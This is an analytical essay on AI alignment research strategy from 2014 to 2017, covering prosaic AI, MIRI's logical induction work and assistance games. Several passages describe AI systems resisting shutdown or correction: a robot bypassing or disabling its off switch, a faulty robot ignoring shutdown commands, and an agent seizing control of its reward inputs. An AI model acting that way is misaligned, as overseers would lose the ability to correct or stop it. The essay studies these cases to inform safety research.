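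Christiano's next premise was that nobody would know how to align it. Such a system would most likely come from reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate. He imagined an automated company that learns to maximise its profit. Its shareholders might do well while they could control it, but as it improved, it could learn to manipulate governments and competitors, and might become more powerful than its owners or the law. People could agree to use only weaker systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

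He also argued that building prosaic AI would not by itself show researchers how to align it. Having the finished system might make them several times more efficient, but prosaic AI by definition involves no deep new insight that could turn a vague safety proposal into a working one.

He therefore disagreed with people who thought useful work was impossible before anyone knew the design. He argued that if AI might be prosaic, researchers may already know roughly what the design is. He thought existing safety proposals depended little on the missing details, and he calculated a limit on how much knowing them could help. If there are four equally likely designs and each needs a completely different safety method, a researcher who picks one today has a 25% chance of being right. Waiting until engineers settle on a design would therefore make the next hour of work at most four times as valuable.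 In general, the limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely design.

Christiano recommended making prosaic AI the field's largest focus, though under the proportional rule a 10% chance would on its own justify only about a tenth of the money. He favored a larger share partly because he expected any advanced AI to use many of the same techniques as prosaic AI, so much of the work would carry over. He also thought prosaic AI was much more likely if advanced AI arrived soon, and guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years. He acknowledged that this figure rested on simple rules of thumb about diminishing returns.

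Other researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. They believed that people would need a much deeper understanding of intelligence before they could build a safe system. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible approach, and that nobody had come close to doing so. He thought the work would be worthwhile even if the pessimists were right, because strong evidence that the problem was insoluble would show people that they could not catch up on safety later, and might persuade AI researchers to coordinate or change direction.

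MIRI's position a year later was less absolute. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) predicted that aligning most kinds of general AI after the fact would require delays of several years. The institute wanted leading developers to steer towards designs that are easier to understand and align. If they could do so, the kind of AI that came first was partly a choice, and a funder might have wanted to pay for work on a better kind instead of preparing for the most likely one. But MIRI spent about $1.9m in 2017, while OpenAI's backers alone had committed $1 billion to their laboratory. MIRI would have needed very persuasive results to redirect an industry of that size, and it did not have them by the end of 2017.

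### Whether anyone expected systems trained on text

Since 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had offered a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, on the theory that a program has to understand writing to predict it well, and predict it well to compress it. Few people treated this theory as a forecast of how engineers would build advanced AI.

Researchers in the 2016 survey expected rapid progress on tasks that involve text. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 8.2 years, write a good high-school history essay in 9.6, and answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 9.8. But Grace and colleagues presented these as separate achievements, alongside folding laundry and playing poker, and did not ask whether a single system trained on text might manage many of them.

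Christiano expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning because he thought other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. Karnofsky said unsupervised learning might prove hard enough to slow the field sharply. In unsupervised learning, a system learns from data without labels or rewards, for example by learning to predict text.

Some people made more accurate predictions in private. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement, recalled in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing in 2017 that general AI would arrive within about five years. He said they promoted a view of AI that put scale first. He was recalling this eight years later, and people could believe in scale without expecting systems trained on text to come first.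 *What just happened?*, a later history of the field, suggests that even the belief in scale spread slowly. It says that Dario Amodei argued in an unpublished memo from around 2018 that a "big blob of compute" would be enough, and that almost nobody at DeepMind held a similar view in 2019. A funder who in 2017 gave systems trained on text only a few per cent chance of coming first was therefore not overlooking a published case for a higher figure.

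### The weights a funder could have defended

No document from these years gives a full set of probabilities, so the ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. They are conditional on AI with general abilities arriving eventually, and are grouped by the main method used to build it. "Deep learning" here includes systems that depend on a few major new ideas, so it is broader than Christiano's prosaic AI. Each column gives the ranges as of the end of that year.

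| Kind of AI that comes first | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 15–45% | 25–60% | 35–70% |
| *Part of this: trained mainly on text* | *1–4%* | *1–5%* | *2–10%* |
| Probabilistic and hybrid systems | 10–30% | 10–25% | 5–20% |
| Hand-designed or logic-based systems | 5–15% | 2–10% | 1–5% |
| Brain emulation and brain-like designs | 5–15% | 2–10% | 1–5% |
| Collections of narrow services | 5–15% | 5–15% | 5–15% |
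| A method nobody had yet described | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–30% |

In 2014, the evidence available to a funder included deep learning's results in images and speech, and a survey in which neural networks were popular but not dominant. By the end of 2016, it also included the Atari-playing program and AlphaGo. Karnofsky had by then called it a "live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough to transform the world. He gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI of some kind would arrive within 20 years.

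MIRI's change of mind carries some weight because the institute had the least stake in deep learning. MIRI (2016) announced in May 2016 that three researchers, half its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on safety for advanced machine learning. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists the assumptions behind this work: future systems might closely resemble current ones, and might arrive soon. MIRI did not yet see this as the scenario to hope for, and a researcher called it "relatively pessimistic" in *MIRI update and fundraising case*. By spring 2017, MIRI thought it more likely than before that general AI would resemble the machine learning of the day, though it still saw a medium-to-high chance that such AI would not exist by 2035.

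The range for collections of narrow services stays the same because none of the technical results tested the idea. The share for an undiscovered method also stays the same, because a few years of success with one approach could not rule out a better one.

All these figures are rough estimates, and their sources are less independent than they look. Karnofsky relied most on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and acknowledged that they were friends, early in their careers and not representative of the field. All three co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano, so several of the main arguments for taking deep learning seriously came from one small group.

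Timing could also change how a funder used the probabilities. In 2017, eight staff at the Future of Humanity Institute wrote down their forecasts for when general AI would arrive. Their middle estimate was 2034, as the philosopher Toby Ord reported in another reply to Yudkowsky. A more cautious funder at the end of 2016 might have given a 20% chance to arrival within 15 years. If this funder thought deep learning had an 80% chance of being the method in that case and a 33% chance otherwise, its overall chance would be 42%. If research were worth ten times as much in the early case, as Christiano guessed, deep learning should get 67% of the weight. If research were worth only three times as much, deep learning should get 53%.

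A funder could act sensibly on such uncertain numbers. Suppose a funder had $10m to grant in 2016 and gave 42.5%, the midpoint of the range, to deep learning and the rest to everything else. Assuming logarithmic returns and no spillover, if the right share for deep learning was at either end of the range (25% or 60%), the grants would have done as much good as $9.4m from a well-informed funder. If the funder had given deep learning only 10% when the right share was 60%, the grants would have done as much good as $4.7m from a well-informed funder.

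## Formal theories of ideal agents and the machines they assumed

A funder can use estimates of which kind of AI will come first only if it knows which research each kind would need. Formal agent theory is the hardest line of research to match to a kind of AI. MIRI, which did most of this work, expected the theory to help whatever kind of AI arrived, while critics thought it would help only if engineers built systems that resembled it.

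Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain what they wanted for general intelligence. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal machine would do it, by searching the tree of all continuations and working backwards from the results. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers know from Shannon's description what a practical chess program should approximate. Nobody had such a description of a machine that can reason about anything.

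They chose only problems that were ready to work on, that few others studied, that mattered specifically for safety, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. They omitted program verification, which uses proofs to check software, because many researchers already worked on it.

### Four problems about ideal agents

The first problem is how a machine should model a world that contains it. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction, a predictor receives a string of ones and zeros, considers every program that could have produced it, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2000, adds actions and a reward. Both theories place the agent outside its environment, but a real machine runs on hardware that is part of the world it is predicting. AIXI's reward also depends only on what it observes, so a very capable agent of this type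 could get a high reward by seizing control of its own inputs. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to define goals in terms of the world itself, which is difficult even for simple goals. For example, designers might want a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine's model of the world uses quantum physics, the designers need a way to identify atoms in that model.

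Decision theory, the second topic, is the study of what makes one action better than another. Suppose two identical programs must each choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting if the other's choice is fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the other's choice as fixed, so it defects. But identical programs always choose alike. A better theory would account for this logical link. It would also have to define what counts as a copy, since the other program might use the same algorithm in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues had some success with programs that read each other's code and act on what they can prove about each other. Some cooperated reliably without letting others exploit them.

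The third topic, logical uncertainty, is the problem of the box whose machinery a reasoner knows but cannot fully work out.

The fourth is trust in successors. A machine that designs a smarter machine cannot predict everything its successor will do, since otherwise the successor would not be smarter. It has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that relies on such a system therefore cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound, or that a successor using the same system is trustworthy. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of these obstacles also appeared in early systems that used probabilities instead of strict proof.

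### Logical induction

MIRI's main result of the period, in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), dealt with logical uncertainty. The paper's opening example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so probability theory requires an ideal reasoner to be at least as confident in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. But a sensible person who has not calculated the digit would give the claim a probability of about 10%.

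Their solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Every day, an algorithm sets a price for every statement in a formal language, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. On day n, a trader can use all the prices so far to choose its orders. An efficient trader must choose them in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

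A share has no settled value until a proof appears, so the definition calculates a trader's net worth each day under every way of labelling statements true or false that is compatible with what the theorem prover has shown by then. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

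Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10. After nine days, the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. On day 10 it owns ten shares worth $10, which it bought for $5. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. The trader exploits the market because its gains keep growing without limit, though it never risked more than $4.50. If the price had risen to $1 soon after the proof, the trader would have made only a limited profit, which the definition allows.

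Garrabrant and colleagues required traders' orders to change continuously with prices, which prevents a paradox. A statement can be defined to be true if its own price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. Traders should then buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

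"Logical Induction" proved that a computer can run a logical inductor. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and gives each one limited budgets. Each day, it combines the orders of a growing number of them into those of a single trader, then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing that day. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

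Many other properties follow from this one condition. For example, suppose the algorithm kept pricing shares in statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents. About a tenth of these statements are true, so a trader could gain an average of 5 cents a share by buying, while limiting how many unsettled shares it held at once. If the price stayed at 15 cents, the trader could gain by selling. So if no efficient program can predict the digits, the price must approach 10 cents.

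A logical inductor can also anticipate proofs. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though nobody can prove this in general and the only way to check a particular output is to run the program. A trader could buy a share in "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" whenever it cost less than 95 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat, making at least 5 cents each time. A logical inductor must not allow unlimited gains, so its price for the nth statement on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even if the theorem prover needs far longer to check that statement.

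Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others followed. These include having accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and trusting its future probabilities more than its present ones. They could not achieve other properties on the list. The algorithm is extremely slow and does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. No computable formula gives the time it will take for the price of a provable statement to come within a given distance of $1.

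*Logical Induction* states that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". Solomonoff's theory is impractical too, but its basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accurate ones and penalising complexity is common in machine learning. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will inspire practical methods in the same way.

The algorithm's reasoning was also hard to inspect, which was a difficulty for research meant to help people understand machines. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues had proved that its probabilities would eventually be good, but in a shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they acknowledged that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Someone who asked why a statement was priced at 80 cents would find only the combined effect of many programs' trades.

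### Would the theory help with any kind of AI?

MIRI argued for formal theory because so little was known about how future AI systems would be designed. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted to develop the basic concepts that engineers were most likely to need. In *Ask MIRI Anything*, a question-and-answer thread from October 2016, MIRI said that, compared with ordinary AI research, it worried less about how to build a practical system and asked how one could achieve a result in principle, given unlimited computing power or extremely powerful machine learning.

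Logical uncertainty is the best example for MIRI's side. Every machine, whether a neural network or a hand-designed program, has limited computing time, so it will sometimes have the rules of a system without having worked out what they imply. But a solution for one kind of machine may not work for another. A programmer who writes a reasoning system by hand could build in an approximation of logical induction. In a neural network, training determines how the system handles uncertainty, so engineers would need a way to train the desired behaviour, or at least to test for it.

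MIRI also hoped the theory would inspire more understandable designs, which it wanted developers to adopt. The theory therefore did not need to fit the neural networks of 2016, but the plan depended on developers being willing to build something else. MIRI was betting on a particular kind of AI, even though it could not yet describe it in detail.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published the most detailed outside assessment of MIRI's work in 2017. He agreed that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfactory and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He thought the strongest argument for MIRI's work was that fundamental understanding protects against problems nobody has foreseen, but he doubted that this particular theory would provide it.

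Dewey gave three rough probabilities:

| Question | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| Will the theory apply to early advanced AI? | About 25% |
| If the theory were mature and there were little other alignment research, would it significantly help researchers build aligned AI? | About 20% |
| Would it still do so, given the other research that people were likely to do? | About 10% |

He based his decisions on the 10% figure. He lowered it from 20% because he thought other research was probably more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He put the chance of this at about 75%. He also expected that if a lack of theory caused trouble, some of it would probably show up in weaker systems first, while researchers still had time to respond.

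He doubted whether the theory would apply, first because he had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The closest comparisons were AIXI and Solomonoff's theory, and the most he could report was that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found AIXI inspiring. He also thought a practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor and still learn nothing about how the network works or fails.

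Dewey gave some weight to the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers, though he acknowledged that good work by outsiders can go unnoticed. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. But AI researchers had taken up some of MIRI's other topics, such as how to make a system accept correction, so he did not think MIRI's outsider status fully explained their lack of enthusiasm.

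Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the AI of 2017. This makes formal agent theory a hedge against that possibility, whether or not it was intended as one. For example, suppose there was a 50% chance that deep learning would come first, and the theory had a 10% chance of applying to it. For the total to be 25%, the theory would need a 40% chance of applying if another kind of AI came first. Four-fifths of the 25% would then come from cases in which deep learning did not come first. A funder who already had plenty of deep-learning research could value the theory for that reason, even without accepting MIRI's claim that it would help with almost any design.

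Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that small decisions early in a design can have large effects later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this choice was still a major source of security flaws. Soares did not expect an advanced AI to need perfect code or a proof of safety. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that its system did not work, or that the team could see the system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time.

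Soares also disputed Dewey's choice of precedents. He argued that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, and that the basic theories of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes were better examples. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian probability to justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

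The example of Bayes shows that a theory of ideal reasoning can help people who work with neural networks, so Dewey may have looked for precedents too narrowly. But researchers can often approximate Bayesian methods with a reasonable amount of computation, while Garrabrant and colleagues could only hope that someone would find practical approximations of their theory. Given the evidence in 2017, it was reasonable to think the theory had a modest chance of helping with neural networks, but much harder to justify treating it as useful for every kind of AI.

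### A second agenda inside MIRI

MIRI had by then begun to hedge against its preferred approach with a machine-learning programme, announced in May 2016. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two agendas. The new agenda assumed that advanced AI might arrive soon, which MIRI (2016) took to mean within 20 years in a workshop presentation. Its aim was to train smarter-than-human systems to carry out large, useful tasks.

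Taylor et al. (2016) described eight research problems, some about giving a system the right goal and others about limiting the damage if the goal was slightly wrong. For example, if a cooking robot found little food in the fridge, a robot that could recognise ambiguous cases would notice that it did not know whether cats are food, and ask. One with deliberately narrow concepts would assume that they are not. Other proposals were to give systems goals with few side effects, or to make them stop once they had done a task well enough instead of using more and more resources to improve the result.

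These ideas suited systems that learn from examples or rewards, but most did not require neural networks. MIRI also called the range of methods a hedge in case some of the problems had no practical solution. The division of staff between the two agendas protected against a different risk, that of preparing for the wrong kind of AI.

According to MIRI (2016), Garrabrant and five others would concentrate on the older topics, and Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and two others would work on machine learning. Soares, who wrote the plan, expected important advances from the first group but only modest progress from the second, because the machine learning programme was so new. The division was not strict, since Taylor and Critch also co-wrote *Logical Induction* with three others.

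Giving half the time to machine learning fits the 25–60% chance a funder could have assigned to deep learning at the end of 2016. The case is less clear for the whole field. Google Brain and OpenAI researchers were starting to work on similar problems in 2016 and had better access to large machine-learning systems, while few people outside MIRI could have done its work on formal theory. The second agenda therefore made MIRI's own work more robust to a surprise, but a researcher who moved to it may have added less to the field than one who stayed with formal theory. The hedge was also fragile because it depended on so few people, and Taylor, the agenda's lead author, left MIRI in 2017.

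### Later history

None of the following evidence was available by the end of 2017, so it does not count for or against the earlier decisions.

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It had started new research directions in 2017, alongside its work on formal theory, and worried that publishing the results could speed up the development of dangerous AI. The policy made it much harder for outsiders to judge the work. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and called for an international halt to the development of the most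 advanced AI.

Large language models also turned out to fit formal agent theory poorly. The theory usually separates what an agent believes from how it decides. Training a language model mixes the two in one network, and engineers cannot take out the decision procedure and connect it to a different model of the world.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, still saw a use for the theory in 2026. In *What just happened?*, he argued that Christiano had wrongly treated work on prosaic AI as an alternative to understanding intelligence. Even if developers built a neural network without understanding how it thinks, researchers might use a theory of intelligence to align it. When a critic objected that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin. He accepted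 that some fields have not produced such theories, and his examples cannot show whether the study of intelligence will produce one.

One of the first people to work on formal agent theory disagreed with him, and saw little connection between the theory and the AI that companies were building in 2026. This contributor, who had found the main result behind an early paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, called the subject "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. He left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding.

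## Assistance games and learning what people want

Even a complete theory of how an ideal agent reasons would leave open what the agent should try to achieve. Designers usually specify this with a reward, which they can easily get wrong, as OpenAI did with its boat-racing program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted machines to learn what people want instead of relying on a reward written in advance.

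### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of rewards that fit a given pattern of behaviour and offered three algorithms for finding one. More than one reward always fits. For instance, a reward that is the same whatever the person does fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

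Many later methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(U/β), where U is its value to the person and β measures how error-prone the person is. Suppose a robot initially treats a person as equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. If β is 1 and the preferred drink is worth 1 more than the other, a tea lover would choose tea 73% of the time, and a coffee lover would choose it 27% of the time. After seeing the person choose tea once, the robot should be 73% confident that they prefer it, and after three times in a row, 95% confident.

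A program needs to know less about the goal to imitate an expert than to outperform one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their program would perform nearly as well as the expert it had watched, measured by the expert's true reward function, even if it never learned that function.

### A game in which it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself whenever the person wanted some. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of serving the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people do a task as they would if no robot were there to learn from them.

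Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game for a person and a robot. It begins with a random draw of θ, a set of numbers describing what the person wants. Only the person sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

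Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot infers that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

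Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. In one example, a demonstrator who ignored the learner went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. Across the experiment, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations did better on all three measures.

The paper proved that the two-player game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that doesn't know θ. That problem is much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, but still very hard. The solution also assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which the paper acknowledged was infeasible with real people.

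### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

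Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a rational person who knows the action's value, the person will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

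*The Off-Switch Game* proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If lightning were equally likely to cut the power whether the action was good or bad, waiting would never be better than both of the other options.

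People also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered a person who makes the right choice with probability p. In the example, deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10p − 0.4 × 20(1 − p) = 14p − 8. This is 4.6 if the person is right 90% of the time, and falls below zero if p is less than 4/7, or about 57%. The robot would then switch itself off, which does no harm. The danger comes when the robot is confident that its action is good:

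| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Robot defers if the person is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 57% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 82% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 98% of the time |

A robot that thinks the person is right 95% of the time would defer in the first two cases and bypass the person in the third. If its 99% confidence is misplaced, the person has no chance to correct it.

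Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the noisily rational model assumes. With β = 10, the person in the original example would allow the good action 73% of the time and the bad one only 12% of the time, so deferring would be worth 3.4. But some people are poor judges even when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the child an off switch.

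Designers can't solve the problem just by making robots extremely uncertain about what a person wants, because such robots will propose useless actions. The loss is greater when a robot has many actions to choose from. The paper also acknowledged that its robot could learn about the goal only from the person's decision. With another source of information, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

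### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in the Berkeley group examined the conflict between obedience and usefulness. If a person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot with a correct model of the person's preferences can do better by occasionally disobeying. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the best orders. But a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that always obeys. In simulations, adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did much less harm than leaving out relevant ones, so Milli and colleagues advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

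They also proposed a safety check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and tests whether, under its model, any plausible preferences would make each order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

In research supported by MIRI, Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such safeguards still relied on too much of the robot's code being correct. In an example from the paper, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. The robot also has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign, so that it values the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the other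 outcomes add. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

If engineers instead build in a shutdown command that the robot cannot override, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid situations in which the command works if it can. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

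The safety check from *Should Robots be Obedient?* might not catch every such fault. Carey described a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the check, and then always performs the bad action. Still, Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a robot with a reliable shutdown module as a player in an assistance game. The objection is strong against relying on uncertainty alone to keep a robot correctable, but much weaker against assistance games in general.

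A deeper problem is that the robot has to know how people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their irrationality. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wanted to win or a good player who wanted to lose. Any behaviour that fits a person who wants something and plans sensibly also fits one who wants the opposite and always chooses what they like least. Favouring simple explanations doesn't help, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler than both.

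Christiano had raised a related difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, arguing that a machine that learns from people has to act better than they do, and so has to know which of their choices were mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans added that a model can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the preferences behind it, so good predictions would not reveal the error.

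Armstrong and Mindermann proposed building in assumptions about people that cannot be learned from observation. They noted that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. Existing methods already made assumptions, such as noisy rationality, so the result did not make the research pointless. It did show that more data would not correct a bad assumption.

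### Which kinds of AI the theory suited

Research on assistance games assumed a machine that plans using an explicit reward, represents its uncertainty about that reward, and has a usable model of how people act. Probabilistic systems fit this best, because programmers could write the possible rewards and the model of the person directly into them. But by the end of 2017, a funder could reasonably have given probabilistic and hybrid systems only a 5–20% chance of coming first.

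Deep reinforcement learning partly fit the assistance-game approach. Engineers already trained such systems on an explicit reward, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a network could learn one from people's comparisons. But training a network to maximise a single best estimate of the reward gives it no incentive to ask questions or defer to people. Engineers would have to represent several possible rewards and train the system in situations where asking helps. This looked difficult in 2017, though nothing about neural networks ruled it out.

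Assistance games suited some other kinds of AI better than others. A narrow service, such as a coffee-making robot, would need only a limited model of its user. A brain emulation would already have desires of its own, so engineers could not simply give it an uncertain reward. A system trained to predict text would have no reward for serving a user, but text contains a lot of evidence about what people want. Open Philanthropy expected the new Berkeley centre to study how machines could learn values from text and video.

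Almost any assistant could treat an instruction as evidence of what the user wants, ask a question when the answer might change its action, and learn from corrections, even if it made no explicit calculations about rewards. Researchers could also start building and testing such assistants immediately, which Christiano counted as a major advantage of learning goals from people. The off-switch theorem would be harder to transfer, because it would not guarantee that a neural network trained to defer would still do so in an unfamiliar situation. In 2017, a funder therefore had good reason to expect assistance games to contribute more to other kinds of AI than formal agent theory would, but mostly through design ideas rather than guarantees.

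### Later history

After 2017, theorists found further limits to the off-switch result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proved that when a machine and a person each see only part of the situation, the machine may have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the machine might have evidence that an action is safe but no way to show it to the person, who would then sensibly press the switch. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objected that assistance games assume people have utility functions and allow uncertainty only about which ones.

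For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, moved from games with fewer than 20 possible goals to one with more than 10^400. The assistant helps a person build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft, but can't see the person's plan. A standard deep reinforcement learning method learned to place almost no blocks, because most of those it placed early in training were wrong. Even with adjustments, it built only about 7% of the house.

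AssistanceZero extends DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network learns to predict the plan of the house and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose AssistanceZero's actions. Working with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections, so when a person removed a block from a wall that was too tall, it removed the other excess blocks.

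Models of human behaviour that assumed people simply maximise their reward predicted real players badly. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play. In a test with real players, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The reward was how closely the building matched the plan, so the experiment did not test what happens when designers specify the reward wrongly.

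Researchers have since made progress on the mathematics. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gave efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn nearly optimal strategies over repeated games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identified conditions under which one round of reasoning about teaching is enough to find the best joint strategy.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied assistance games to language models. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what a user might mean and estimate how likely each meaning is. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

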